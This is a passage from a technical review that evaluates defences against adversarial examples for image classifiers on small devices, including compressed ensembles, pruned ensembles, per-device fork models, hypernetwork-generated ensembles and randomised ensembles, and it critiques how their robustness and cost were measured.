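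The second component is a scheduler, which lets the denoiser clean the next camera frame while the classifier works on the current one, and gives both priority over other networks on the same graphics processor. Together, the two components reduced the average time per image by up to 51.72%. The scheduler alone reduced it by up to 41.3%, and Tucker decomposition alone by about 17%. With four other networks running on the board, the combined reduction was still 48.36%.

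If the full reduction applies to the 247 ms total, denoising and classification together take about 119 ms, still 38% longer than the classifier takes without a defence. Some of the improvement may come from the software, because Kim and Joo wrote their scheduler in C++ and compared it with models running in standard PyTorch. Overlapping the two networks raises the number of frames per second, but each frame still passes through both, so the arithmetic and the energy needed for it remain. Kim and Joo did not measure energy.

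### Which protections suit which devices?

Tsiatsikas and colleagues discuss a wider set of protections in their review of models that run on devices. They report that, in an earlier survey, Huckelberry and colleagues considered adversarial training feasible on microcontrollers, along with secure boot, which stops a device from starting altered software, and hardware locks against reading out memory. The survey team ruled out stronger measures as too demanding, including connections encrypted with the TLS protocol and obfuscation, which scrambles a model so that a thief cannot easily use it.

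The boundary is less sharp than that, since the review also describes a system that isolates and checks models on Arm's Cortex-M microcontrollers. Phones and larger embedded computers have more options. On these devices, many of the systems in the review obfuscate a model or run its sensitive layers in a protected part of the processor. Tsiatsikas and colleagues warn that homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted data, may be impractical on any device with tight resources, as may differential privacy, which adds noise to protect personal data.

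Of these measures, only adversarial training makes the classifier's answers more robust. The others protect the weights or the user's data, but they can support a combined defence by denying the attacker white-box access. A memory lock adds no MACs, so on a microcontroller it may be worth adding before a second ensemble member, although an attacker can still query the device and build a substitute model.

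### Why operation counts are a poor substitute for measurements

Papers on defences for small devices often count arithmetic operations instead of measuring performance on the devices themselves. In *Lightweight Neural Networks for Adversarial Defense*, Yadulla, Konda and colleagues describe their pruned models as highly suitable for edge computing, but they judged efficiency by operation counts and ran the experiments on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. Their results may help a designer choose a smaller network, but they don't show whether it would keep up with a camera's frame rate or how long the battery would last.

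In the eDenoizer experiments, processing time did not fall in proportion to operations or memory. Cutting the denoiser's operations by a quarter shortened the combined processing time by about 17%, or 13% when other networks shared the processor. When Kim and Joo also applied Tucker decomposition to Inception-V3, the classifier's memory use fell from 105 to 59 MB, but it ran more slowly. Its convolutions were already narrow, so the added layers took more time than the decomposition saved.

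Existing methods allow better measurements. In MLPerf Tiny, the device runs a network at least ten times and for at least ten seconds, and the tester repeats this five times and takes the median speed. An external monitor powers the processor and records the energy used per inference. However, the benchmark excludes preprocessing from the measurement, so a tester who applied it unchanged to a hybrid defence could count the purifier as preprocessing and report almost no extra time or energy. A fair test would measure from the arrival of the raw image to the device's final answer.

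*Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics* (2026) is one of the few papers that measure the energy use of a layered defence. It uses Akida, a neuromorphic chip that computes with brief pulses and needs less energy when there are fewer of them. Without a defence, the anomaly detector used 48.2 microjoules per inference. Adding a layer that randomly encodes the input raised this to 51.4 microjoules and reduced the success rate of an attack on pulse timing from 75.8% to 35.0%. The full defence reduced the success rate to 25.1% and used 45.1 microjoules, 6.4% less than the undefended detector.

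A likely explanation is that the later layers suppress pulses, which reduces computation as well as removing the attack. An ordinary microcontroller usually takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number, so the same defence would probably increase its energy use.

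## Can compressed models make an ensemble affordable?

Compressing the members of an ensemble is the most direct way to reduce the memory and computation it needs. If each member takes a quarter of its usual memory, four fit in the space of one uncompressed network. Quantisation stores and computes a network with fewer bits per number, and pruning removes some of its weights. Engineers already use both to fit ordinary networks onto small devices. But robust networks need more capacity than ordinary ones, so compression tends to weaken each member, and the ensemble has to make up for that loss before it can be more robust than a single uncompressed network.

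### One 32-bit network and two low-precision ones

In *EMPIR*, Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran (2020) built an ensemble of three networks with the same layout. One uses 32-bit numbers and the other two use between 2 and 4 bits. Earlier studies had found that low-precision networks often keep more accuracy under attack than 32-bit ones but are less accurate on clean images. The three networks vote, which is meant to combine both advantages.

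Rounding to k bits moves a value v between 0 and 1 to the nearest of 2ᵏ evenly spaced levels:

$$q_k(v)=\frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^k-1)\,v\big)}{2^k-1}$$

Two-bit precision rounds values inside the network to 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If an attacker raises a value from 0.40 to 0.48, the result stays the same, because both round to 1/3. This is roughly why low precision might help. But raising a value from 0.49 to 0.51 moves the result from 1/3 to 2/3, so rounding removes some small changes and enlarges others.

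Sen and colleagues express the cost as a multiple of one 32-bit network. For M networks at 32 bits and N low-precision ones, with kᵢ bits each, it is

$$\text{storage}=M+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{k_i}{32},\qquad \text{time}=M+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{r_{32}}{r_{k_i}}$$

Here r_b is the number of b-bit operations the hardware performs per second. The two small CIFAR-10 members have 4-bit and 2-bit weights, so storage is 1 + 4/32 + 2/32, or 1.19. The time is also 1.19 if the hardware performs eight times as many 4-bit operations per second as 32-bit ones, and sixteen times as many 2-bit ones. Some graphics processors and AI chips have circuits for such arithmetic. When choosing ensembles, Sen and colleagues allowed at most 25% extra storage and time, and a loss of at most two points of clean accuracy.

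The CIFAR-10 results, with a budget of 0.1 for every attack except Carlini–Wagner, were as follows:

| Attack | One 32-bit network | EMPIR |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 74.54% | 72.56% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 13.38% | 48.51% |
| FGSM, one step | 10.28% | 20.45% |
| BIM, 40 steps from the original image | 11.97% | 24.59% |
| PGD, 40 steps from a random start | 10.69% | 13.55% |
| Average of the four attacks | 11.58% | 26.78% |

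Average accuracy more than doubled, but an attacker would choose the attack that works best. Against the most effective attack on each system, accuracy rose only from 10.28% to 13.55%.

More than half of the rise in the average comes from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that works and has no fixed budget. The 48.51% accuracy therefore means that the attack's search failed on nearly half of the test images within 50 steps, not that adversarial examples are far from those images. EMPIR's accuracy also differs by 11 points between BIM and PGD, which is another reason for caution because the two attacks differ only in where they start.

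EMPIR also scored higher than an adversarially trained network, which kept only 8.52% accuracy under PGD. But that network was trained on perturbations of up to 0.3, or about 77 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. This is nearly ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget and probably too large for the network to learn much.

### How averaging the probabilities defeated the vote

To attack the voting ensemble, Sen and colleagues averaged the gradients of only the members that voted for the winning class. That set can change at each step, so the attack may target two networks, then one, then a different pair. Once a wrong class wins, the gradient comes only from members that already misclassify the input.

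Tramèr and colleagues used a simpler attack. They averaged the class probabilities of the three networks and ran PGD on the cross-entropy of the result:

$$\hat p_c(x)=\tfrac13\big(p_{1,c}(x)+p_{2,c}(x)+p_{3,c}(x)\big),\qquad L=-\log \hat p_y(x)$$

The average changes smoothly as the networks' probabilities change, and every member contributes to it at every step. If a member gives the correct class almost no probability, that probability can't fall much further, so the gradient comes mostly from the other members. The rounding steps have no usable gradient, but the released EMPIR code already contained an approximation for them. With 100 steps, accuracy fell to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031, less than a third of the budget in the original test.

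This loss is an imperfect match for the vote, because the average can still favour the correct class after two of the three members have switched to a wrong one. Tramèr and colleagues knew this and planned to write a better loss if they needed one. They didn't need one, but they suggest that a loss matched to the vote might reduce the remaining 1.5% to zero.

### The overhead on an 8-bit device

EMPIR's low overhead also depends on comparing it with a 32-bit network, whereas microcontrollers usually run 8-bit networks. With one 8-bit member in place of the 32-bit one, storage becomes

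$$1+\frac{4}{8}+\frac{2}{8}=1.75$$

The extra storage is now 75% instead of 19%. For the 96 KB CIFAR-10 network from the previous section, the ensemble would take 168 KB. Three 8-bit members would take 288 KB, so low precision still saves flash memory.

Using fewer bits may not save any time. A processor without arithmetic for numbers smaller than 8 bits has to unpack each 2-bit or 4-bit weight and then use the ordinary 8-bit operation. Each member then takes at least as long as the 8-bit one, so the ensemble takes three times as long as a single 8-bit network, or slightly more because of the unpacking. A chip with native low-bit arithmetic could come closer to 1.75 times.

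A designer could also leave out the large member. On MNIST, Sen and colleagues tested three low-precision networks that together needed as much storage as one 8-bit network, or a quarter of the storage of one 32-bit network. The three networks classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly and 56.9% under FGSM, compared with 99.2% and 31% for three 32-bit networks. The storage saving is attractive, but accuracy under a one-step attack on handwritten digits is weak evidence of robustness.

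### Does low precision make a network harder to fool?

Tests on 8-bit networks give little support for the idea that EMPIR's low-precision members are robust and only its vote is weak. If that were the case, EMPIR would still be a reasonable starting point.

Rounding turns a smooth function into a step function with no useful gradient, so it can cause gradient masking. Attacks that estimate the gradient from small changes in the model's scores can also fail, because rounding may erase those changes.

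Costa and Pinto's earlier experiments, as reported by Huckelberry and colleagues, show this pattern. One attack that estimates gradients from the network's output scores reduced a 32-bit CIFAR-10 network from 88.3% to 24.7% accuracy, but left the 8-bit version at its original 87.5%. Two attacks that use only the predicted class reduced the same 8-bit network to 6.5% and 13.0%, about as low as the 32-bit one. If the 8-bit network were robust, those attacks should have failed too.

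Huckelberry and colleagues avoided the staircase effect of rounding by preparing adversarial examples on a separate network without rounding, then testing them on the target. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.3% to 38.0% for an 8-bit network and from 84.8% to 40.2% for the 32-bit version. With 1,000 test images, a two-point difference is within sampling error, so the two networks were about equally easy to fool.

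In detecting people in pictures, the 8-bit network's accuracy fell from 86.1% to 75.7% and the 32-bit network's from 86.5% to 74.4%. The smaller drop may be partly due to a poorer substitute model, which classified only about 72% of ordinary pictures correctly.

Huckelberry and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of a weakness specific to quantised hardware. Their figures fit a simpler explanation at least as well: 8-bit rounding has little effect on robustness but blocks some common attacks. A designer can use 8-bit members to save memory, but should not count the rounding as a defence.

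The same adversarial images worked about equally well on the 8-bit and 32-bit versions of each network, so ensemble members that differ only in this way probably have nearly the same weaknesses and add little diversity. Two-bit networks differ more from the original, but the 1.5% result for EMPIR suggests that even this difference does not stop a joint attack.

### Pruning one network in four ways

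Jung and Song (2025), in *Two is Better than One*, start from one adversarially trained network and prune it in several ways to create the members. Their method is called Efficient Ensemble Defense, or EED. It assigns each weight or channel an importance score and removes those with the lowest scores. The members differ because EED uses four scores:

- **Weight size.** A weight's score is its absolute value, scaled within its layer. Small weights go first.
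- **Effect on the loss.** The score estimates how much the loss under attack would rise if the weight were zero.
- **Path to the output.** A neuron's score depends on the neurons it feeds and the strength of those connections.
- **Channel scaling.** Networks often rescale each channel during training, and the score multiplies the weight by that scale.

The second score follows from a standard approximation. Near the end of training, the loss is nearly flat in each weight, so the first derivative contributes little. Removing a weight w then raises the loss by about

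$$I(w)=\frac12\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w^2}\,w^2$$

A weight of 0.5 with a second derivative of 0.1 scores 0.0125, and a weight of 0.2 with a second derivative of 2 scores 0.04. Pruning by effect on the loss therefore removes the first weight, although pruning by size would remove the second.

The third score works backwards through the network. If Iˡ is the list of scores for the neurons in layer l and W is the matrix of weights leading to the next layer, then

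$$I^{\,l}=|W|^{\top}I^{\,l+1}$$

For example, a neuron might have connections with weights 0.5 and −2 to two neurons whose scores are 1 and 0.1. Its score is then 0.5 × 1 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.7.

Jung and Song prune with adversarial examples to try to keep the weights that matter under attack. The pruning process also determines how much to remove from each layer, using a technique from an earlier method called HARP. At a total sparsity of 80%, the whole ensemble has a fifth of the original network's weights. Each member keeps 5% of the original number, so the ensemble can have four members.

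The members also differ in their training data. Jung and Song divide the images into four parts and train every member on one shared part and one of the other three. The three possible training sets and four scores give 12 candidate members.

### Choosing the members and training them together

Twelve candidates can form 4,083 teams of two or more. To choose one, EED measures how often the members fail on the same attacked images:

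$$RD=1-\frac{p_{\text{two}}}{p_{\text{one}}}$$

Here p_one is the probability that a randomly chosen member fails, and p_two is the probability that two randomly chosen members both fail. The score is 1 if members never fail together and 0 if they always do.

In an example with three ensemble members and 100 attacked images, no member fails on 40 images, exactly one fails on 30, two fail on 20 and all three fail on 10. The members make 30 + 40 + 30 = 100 errors in 300 answers, so p_one is 0.33. Each image has three possible pairs of members, which gives 300 pairs in total. Both members fail in 20 + 30 = 50 of these pairs, so p_two is 0.17 and the score is 0.5. Members with the same average failure rate but independent errors would score 0.67.

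Jung and Song look for the smallest team whose score meets a demanding threshold of 0.7. If each member fails on half of the attacked images, two members would have to fail together on at most 15%, compared with 25% if their errors were independent. Such a score is easier to reach if each adversarial example targets only one member. He and colleagues showed with three detectors that members can fail on different images in that kind of test and still fail together under a joint attack.

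After choosing a team, EED trains its members together with the loss

$$L_{\text{EED}}=L_E+\omega L_R+\gamma L_C,\qquad L_C=\lambda_1\sum_i\|W_i\|_1+\lambda_2\sum_i\|h_i\|_0$$

L_E combines each member's ordinary loss with the diversity term from DVERGE. L_R penalises very confident predictions on images that the ensemble gets wrong, an idea taken from iGAT. L_C keeps the members small by penalising the total size of the weights and the number of non-zero outputs.

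These terms have a large effect. On CIFAR-10 at 80% sparsity, the full method kept 48.13% accuracy under AutoAttack. Without L_R it kept 36.37%, without L_C 31.59%, and without either 28.94%. Jung and Song suggest that L_C matters because without it the ensemble must have fewer members to stay within the size limit. A single network pruned with HARP kept 45.36%, so combining pruned networks without either term was far worse than pruning one network well.

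The four importance scores alone also added little. When every member trained on the same images, the ensemble kept 45.74%, 0.38 points more than HARP. Most of the remaining gain came with the different data and the larger pool of candidates. The choice of diversity term mattered less, since replacing DVERGE's term with ADP's gave 46.87% and replacing it with GAL's gave 47.50%.

### Robustness and speed at 80% sparsity

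The headline result compares EED with the uncompressed ResNet-18, an 18-layer network with 11.2 million weights, on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255:

| Model | Weights | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Speed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Uncompressed | 11.2 million | 87.05% | 48.02% | 1.00× |
| HARP | 2.2 million | 83.84% | 45.36% | 1.81× |
| EED | 2.2 million | 86.13% | 48.13% | 1.86× |

EED matched the original network's robustness with a fifth of its weights, but lost about one point of clean accuracy. On VGG-16, a different type of network, EED was slightly less robust than the original (47.49% compared with 48.52%).

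When Jung and Song removed 90% of the weights from a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, its robust accuracy fell from 28.79% to 26.89%. With the best of the other pruning methods they tested, robust accuracy was 24.75%.

However, EED needs much more training than the network it starts from, a ResNet-18 trained for 100 passes over the data. EED prunes each of the 12 candidates for 20 passes, fine-tunes each one for 40, and trains the team together for 80. Assuming four members, half the data for each candidate and no computation saved by skipping zeros, the total is about 780 passes' worth of computation, including the original 100. Some of EED's robustness may come from the extra training, so a fair test would give a single pruned network the same amount. Jung and Song acknowledge that training is computationally demanding.

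### When can the ensemble stop?

EED runs its members one at a time and can stop before it reaches the last. After member t, it averages the predictions so far into ȳₜ and computes

$$q_t=\mathrm{sig}\big(a\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar y_t\,\|\,\bar y_{t-1})+b\,c_t^2\big),\qquad \text{stop at } \arg\max_t\; q_t\prod_{i<t}(1-q_i)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much the newest member changed the average. The term cₜ is the highest class probability, and sig converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The aim is to stop adding members when the average is confident and no longer changing much.

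For example, suppose q is 0.3 after the first member and 0.6 after the second. Stopping after the first scores 0.3, and stopping after the second scores 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. No later point can score above 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, so the device can stop without running the third member.

The printed formula is probably incomplete, because it would always stop the ensemble after one member. After the first member there is no earlier average to compare with, so only the confidence term remains. If b is positive, as it must be for confidence to favour stopping, q₁ is above one half and no later point can score higher. Jung and Song also mention thresholds for both quantities, which the program presumably subtracts before computing q.

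Jung and Song tested the ensemble with and without the stopping rule:

| Weights removed | Stopping rule | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Speed |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | Yes | 86.13% | 48.13% | 1.86× |
| 80% | No | 86.20% | 48.11% | 1.80× |
| 50% | Yes | 86.15% | 52.35% | 1.64× |
| 50% | No | 85.93% | 50.76% | 1.27× |

At 80% sparsity the rule saves only about 3% of the time, so nearly all of the 1.86-fold speed-up comes from pruning. At 50% sparsity it saves 23%, and the ensemble is 1.59 points more robust with the rule, even though it uses fewer members. Jung and Song suggest that members of a larger ensemble may conflict with each other.

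Another explanation is that the rule weakens the attack. A small change to the image can alter the number of members that run, and the gradient does not reflect this. Jung and Song do not say whether their attacks included the stopping rule. If the attacks targeted the whole ensemble and the rule was applied only afterwards, the test measured how well adversarial examples transfer to a slightly different system. If the attacks did include the rule, they could still have lost the gradient when the number of members changed.

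A proper test would attack each possible stopping point separately and keep any example that fools the finished system. It would also try to make the first member confident in a wrong class, because the device might then stop before the other members can correct the error. The attacker would have to fool only one network with a twentieth of the original weights. The next section covers the opposite attack, which keeps the device computing for as long as possible, along with the adaptive methods.

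### How does EED compare with one well-pruned network?

A public benchmark of adversarial pruning, which tries to preserve robustness while pruning, gives an independent standard for the single-network methods. Its developers surveyed 26 methods and found that the inventors of only nine had tested them with AutoAttack. They retrained the 11 methods with usable code on the same networks and tested them with AutoAttack. For the four methods with a comparable published PGD figure, that figure was 1.7 to 6.4 points higher than the AutoAttack result.

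The table compares EED with HARP and Flying Bird, the strongest single-network methods at very high sparsity. Flying Bird removes and restores weights during training. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack. The 80% row comes from Jung and Song, and the HARP and Flying Bird figures below it come from the benchmark.

| Weights removed | EED | HARP | Flying Bird |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
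| 80% | 86.13 / 48.13 | 83.84 / 45.36 | 81.07 / 44.41 |
| 90% | 83.26 / 46.85 | 83.38 / 45.40 | 80.69 / 46.49 |
| 95% | 74.36 / 45.69 | 83.38 / 45.69 | 77.42 / 46.10 |
| 99% | – | 83.11 / 45.50 | 75.40 / 42.02 |

EED's lead in robustness shrinks as the networks get sparser. Its robust accuracy is 0.36 points higher than Flying Bird's at 90% sparsity and slightly lower at 95%. At 95%, HARP matches EED's robust accuracy and is nine points more accurate on clean images. At 99%, HARP is still within about three points of the 80%-sparse EED ensemble on both measures, with one-twentieth as many weights.

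The lead at 80% sparsity may also be too large. Flying Bird's robust accuracy is 44.41% at 80% sparsity in Jung and Song's results but 46.49% at 90% in the benchmark. Removing more weights should not normally make a network more robust, so Flying Bird may be capable of higher robust accuracy at 80% than Jung and Song report.

Some of EED's published figures also need checking. At 95% sparsity, Jung and Song list clean accuracies for seven other methods, and five of them are identical to the benchmark's figures for 99%. This looks like a copying error, and it makes the other methods seem less accurate than they are. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, EED's accuracies at 50% and 80% sparsity are the same to two decimals for clean images and all four attacks. For CIFAR-10 at 50%, one table gives 88.07% clean accuracy and another gives 86.15%. Small differences between methods deserve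 little weight until someone repeats the tests, although none of these problems shows that EED fails.

The benchmark also suggests a comparison that needs less computation. Its developers removed the smallest weights, using a simple rule to vary the share removed from each layer. At 90% sparsity, a ResNet-18 pruned this way had 42.19% accuracy under AutoAttack, higher than some far more complicated methods achieved. An ensemble of pruned networks should at least have to beat a simple method like this with the same training time.

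### Scattered zeros on small processors

Jung and Song measured speed on an RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card with 48 GB of memory that can draw 300 watts. Removing 80% of the weights made the system only 1.86 times as fast, when ideally it would be five times as fast if computation fell in proportion. The speed-up may be quite different on a microcontroller or phone.

If pruning leaves zeros scattered through the network, the device must either store them or record where the remaining weights belong. At 8 bits, the 2.2 million weights of the 80% ensemble take 2.2 MB, more than the 2 MB of flash on the larger microcontroller board in the previous section. Storing the distance from each weight to the next takes another byte per weight, which doubles the total to about 4.5 MB. The uncompressed network takes 11.2 MB, so pruning still saves memory on an embedded computer.

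The processor also has to skip the zeros efficiently. If it multiplies by them as usual, each of the four members takes as long to run as the original network. An image that needs all four then takes about four times as long as it would on the original network, instead of a little over half as long. The stopping rule would save time only on images that need fewer than four members.

Removing whole filters avoids the problem because it leaves a smaller network that runs faster on ordinary hardware. But it usually reduces robustness more than removing individual weights does. In the benchmark, HARP with 90% sparsity on ResNet-18 kept 45.40% accuracy under AutoAttack and 83.38% on clean images when it removed individual weights, but 41.59% and 77.88% when it removed filters. TwinRep did better with filters, keeping 44.30% under AutoAttack and 78.41% on clean images. For a processor that cannot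 skip zeros, a single network with whole filters removed is more practical than four networks with scattered zeros.

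## Can a device run only part of the defence on each input?

Most images that reach a camera are untampered and easy to classify, so running every ensemble member on every image wastes time and energy. Efficient Ensemble Defense skips some members once its running average settles. Other systems stop as soon as a few members agree, fit the size of the ensemble to the time available, or run a single member chosen at random. These methods can save a lot of computation on ordinary images, but an attacker can look for an image that makes the device do as much computation as possible.

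### Members that each device trains for itself

When every unit of a product carries the same network, one adversarial example can fool them all. In *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Yan and Tan (2019) let each device make its own ensemble members after it leaves the factory. They call this fork moving target defence. A moving target defence keeps changing a system so that an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date.

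The device copies the factory network and adds random noise to the weights. For a weight matrix W, it draws the noise for each entry evenly from the range

$$\big[\,w\cdot\min(W),\;\;w\cdot\max(W)\,\big]$$

Here w sets the strength of the noise and is 0.2 by default. If a layer's weights run from −0.5 to 0.4, each changes by between −0.10 and +0.08. To turn the noisy copy into a fork model, the device retrains it on stored images until its accuracy on a separate validation set has not improved for five passes through the data. Starting from the factory network shortens training from 44 passes to 13 on CIFAR-10 and from 22 to 13 on a set of German road signs.

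A Jetson AGX Xavier took about 45 minutes to make 20 road-sign models. If the board draws its full 30 watts, this uses about 22 watt-hours, more than twice the capacity of the camera battery in the earlier example. Song and colleagues suggest that an electric car could retrain its models while it charges overnight. The car also has to store the training images and all 20 models. The models take up about 100 MB, by a rough count from the published layer sizes, which fits easily on a Jetson but not on a microcontroller.

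To classify an image, the device follows these steps:

1. Run three fork models, chosen at random.
2. If a large enough share of them give the same answer, accept it and stop.
3. Otherwise, run another randomly chosen model and check again.
4. If all 20 models have run without enough agreement, flag the image as adversarial.

A flagged image can go to a person. If nobody is available, the device uses the most common answer.

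The rule works if an adversarial example misleads only some of the models, or misleads them in different ways. In preliminary tests, examples made on the factory network fooled a separately trained network 7% to 17% of the time. When 20 such networks classified the same adversarial examples, they disagreed on 51% of them. All 20 agreed on the rest, and 99.5% of those examples fooled none of the networks.

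With a threshold of 50% agreement, the device ran an average of 3.08 models per image. When it required all answers to match, it ran an average of 8.37. Under this stricter rule, the device stops after three models if they all agree. Otherwise it runs all 20, because further votes can't make the result unanimous. It stopped at three in 68% of tests, which gives an average of 0.68 × 3 + 0.32 × 20 ≈ 8.4.

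A device that passes flagged images to a person could therefore save more. Under the unanimous rule, the first three models determine whether the device raises an alarm, so the other 17 are useful only when it has to choose an answer by itself.

The two thresholds reduced processing time to about 20% and 50% of the time needed to run all 20 models in parallel. The time saved was proportionally smaller than the reduction in the number of models run, because running the models in parallel was 1.25 to 1.45 times as fast as running them one after another.

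Without a person's help, accuracy on ordinary road signs was about 97%, and early stopping lowered it by only about 0.1 points. With a false-alarm rate of 4% and a person classifying the flagged images, nearly 100% of attacks failed, and early stopping lowered that share by 2.2 points. Song and colleagues assume that this person never makes a mistake.

However, the attacks in these tests were weak, because they targeted only the factory network and looked for the smallest change that would fool it. Such a change barely crosses that network's decision boundary, so another network often resists it. On CIFAR-10, larger changes transferred more often. An attacker who has the factory network and the training data, as Song and colleagues assume, could also make a set of fork models and attack them all together. The reported defence rates do not cover this attack. Giving each device different models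 still helps in practice, because an attacker who opens one camera does not learn the models in another.

### A new ensemble for every frame

Retraining is too slow for renewing the models while a car is moving. *Sardino* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2022) replaces retraining with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. The hypernetwork takes 256 random numbers and produces a small road-sign classifier. Different random numbers give a different classifier, so the device can make a new ensemble for every camera frame. Generating 100 classifiers took about 10 ms on the AGX Xavier.

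The hypernetwork learns by minimising the sum of two terms:

$$L_{\text{class}}+\exp\big(-\mathrm{Var}(\theta)\big)$$

L_class is the usual classification loss of the generated networks, and Var(θ) measures how much their weights θ vary across networks. The second term shrinks as the networks become more different. During training, another network generates perturbations to mislead the classifiers, and the hypernetwork learns to generate classifiers that resist them.

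The 100,000 classifiers that Song and colleagues generated were 94.6% to 96.9% accurate on ordinary road signs, compared with 96.6% for a conventionally trained one. The device does not have time to check each new ensemble before using it. Testing 100 classifiers on 4,410 images took 7.2 seconds, during which about 180 frames would arrive at 25 frames per second.

The hypernetwork also needs about as much storage as 64 classifiers, because its final layers use 64 stored weights to produce each classifier weight. Its size stays the same however many classifiers it generates. By a rough count, for images of 32 × 32 pixels, generating a classifier takes about 4 million MACs and running it once takes 4.5 million, so generating a new ensemble for every frame nearly doubles the arithmetic.

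Sardino then chooses how many classifiers to run. If the camera delivers F frames per second, finding the signs in a frame takes t_d seconds and the frame contains k signs, the time available for each sign is

$$T_{\text{sign}}=\frac{1/F-t_d}{k}$$

At 25 frames per second, a frame lasts 40 ms. If detection takes 18 ms and the frame contains two signs, Sardino has 11 ms to classify each one. With four signs, it has 5.5 ms each. Before each classification, a decision tree predicts how long ensembles of different sizes would take, based on the graphics processor's load and power use over the last 100 ms. Sardino then picks the largest ensemble, from three to 100 members, that should finish in time.

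Song and colleagues installed the system behind a car's windscreen and drove it around Singapore. To make the test harder, they had Sardino classify every detected object, up to nine in a frame, and not only the road signs. The average processing time stayed close to the target:

| Frame size | Frames per second | Target | Average time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 320 × 320 | 30 | 33 ms | 33.0 ms |
| 416 × 416 | 24 | 41.7 ms | 40.4 ms |
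| 512 × 512 | 20 | 50 ms | 50.5 ms |

Even when the average time is close to the target, some frames finish late. In a test on recorded video, individual frames differed from the 40 ms target by up to about 2 ms. The planner cannot meet the target if the sign detector is too slow. With 512 × 512 frames and a 33 ms target, detection alone took longer than 33 ms. The predictions were less reliable on the smaller Jetson Nano, where the typical error ranged from 1.5 to 11.6 ms depending on the data used to train the decision tree. At 30 frames per second, an error of 11.6 ms is more than a third of the time available for each frame.

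The road test measured timing, and a separate video test measured how well Sardino rejects objects that are not signs, but neither used adversarial examples. Song and colleagues tested adversarial examples on stored images of German road signs, assuming the attacker had the training data but not the hypernetwork. At a false-alarm rate of about 2%, the share of attacks that failed ranged from 88.2% for printed patches to 97.5% for the Carlini–Wagner attack. The patches fooled the attacker's own substitute network on only 33.1% of images, so most would probably have failed without Sardino.

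Much of the protection depends on keeping the ensemble secret. When the attacker had the exact ensemble in use, 52% of adversarial examples evaded detection at a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. An ensemble that changes every frame is hard to steal before it is replaced, but an attacker who steals the hypernetwork can generate similar ensembles. When Song and colleagues made adversarial examples on one such ensemble, far fewer succeeded than when the attacker had the exact members. A stronger attack would generate new members at every step and average their gradients, as Zhang and colleagues did with the multi-resolution ensemble.

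### Drawing one member at random

A randomised ensemble needs only as much computation per image as a single network, though the device must store all the members. If four of the CIFAR-10 networks from the microcontroller example share the board, classifying an image with one of them takes 0.24 seconds, compared with 0.98 seconds for all four.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) use game theory to argue for this approach in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. A defender chooses a classifier, and an attacker chooses how to alter the images, with a small penalty for each change. Against a fixed classifier, the attacker does best by moving only the images near the decision boundary. Suppose the classifier separates cats from dogs, and the attacker moves all the cats near the boundary to the dog side. Any image now in the strip they came from is probably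 a dog, so the defender should label that strip "dog". This moves the boundary, and a different attack becomes best.

Pinot and colleagues prove that this game has no stable pair of a fixed classifier and a fixed attack. They also prove that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers has a better worst-case guarantee. To build such a mixture, they adversarially trained one network and then trained a second on adversarial examples made against the first. On CIFAR-10, the mixture was 55% accurate under adaptive PGD, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone.

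A good mixture exists in theory, but this training method may not find it. Adaptive PGD, which stalls when the members' gradients are opposite, can also fail when they are at right angles. Suppose two linear models classify an image correctly, and their decision boundaries are at right angles, each 0.9ε from the image. A step of length ε straight towards either boundary fools one model, so the system is wrong half the time. PGD on the average loss steps diagonally between the two directions and moves only 0.71ε towards each boundary, so it fools neither model.

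The ARC attack from *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* takes the members one at a time. It estimates where each member's nearest boundary lies, tries a step across it, and keeps the step if the system's expected accuracy does not rise. The table shows the results for two-member ensembles trained with the method of Pinot and colleagues, all on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Network | Single adversarially trained model | Randomised pair, adaptive PGD | Randomised pair, ARC |
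|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.23% | 59.27% | 44.59% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |

The pairs were 4 to 5 points less robust than one network, although they had seemed 10 to 15 points more robust. Restarting PGD from ten random points did not reveal the problem, because the attack was still maximising the wrong quantity. With the restarts, the ResNet-20 pair scored 62.95%, slightly more than before.

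The second network caused the loss. It had learned only from the first network's adversarial examples and had almost no robustness of its own. The first network classified 45.66% of attacked images correctly, and the system chose it about 90% of the time. It therefore contributed about 0.9 × 45.66% = 41.1% to the accuracy, close to the measured 40.71%. Using the first network for every image would have given higher accuracy under attack.

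A follow-up by the researchers behind ARC gives the exact condition under which randomisation helps. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, consider two classifiers that an attacker can fool on shares r₁ and r₂ of the images. Let q be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either one, but cannot fool both with the same perturbation. Choosing between them with equal probability gives a failure rate of

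$$r=\frac{r_1+r_2-q}{2}$$

The randomised pair fails less often than the better classifier only if q is larger than the difference between r₁ and r₂. For example, suppose the classifiers fail on 50% and 54% of images. If q is 20%, the randomised pair fails on 42%. If q is 3%, it fails on 50.5%, so the better classifier should run every time. Choosing between the classifiers with unequal odds never improves on the better of these two options, equal odds or always running the better classifier.

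For more members, with failure rates in increasing order, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that

$$\min_{k}\frac{r_k}{k}\;\le\; r\;\le\; r_M$$

The upper limit means that a randomised ensemble is never less robust than its weakest member. Averaging the members' outputs gives no such guarantee. The lower limit means that randomising over five members that each fail on 58% of images could at best reduce the failure rate to 11.6%, and only if no perturbation made more than one of them fail.

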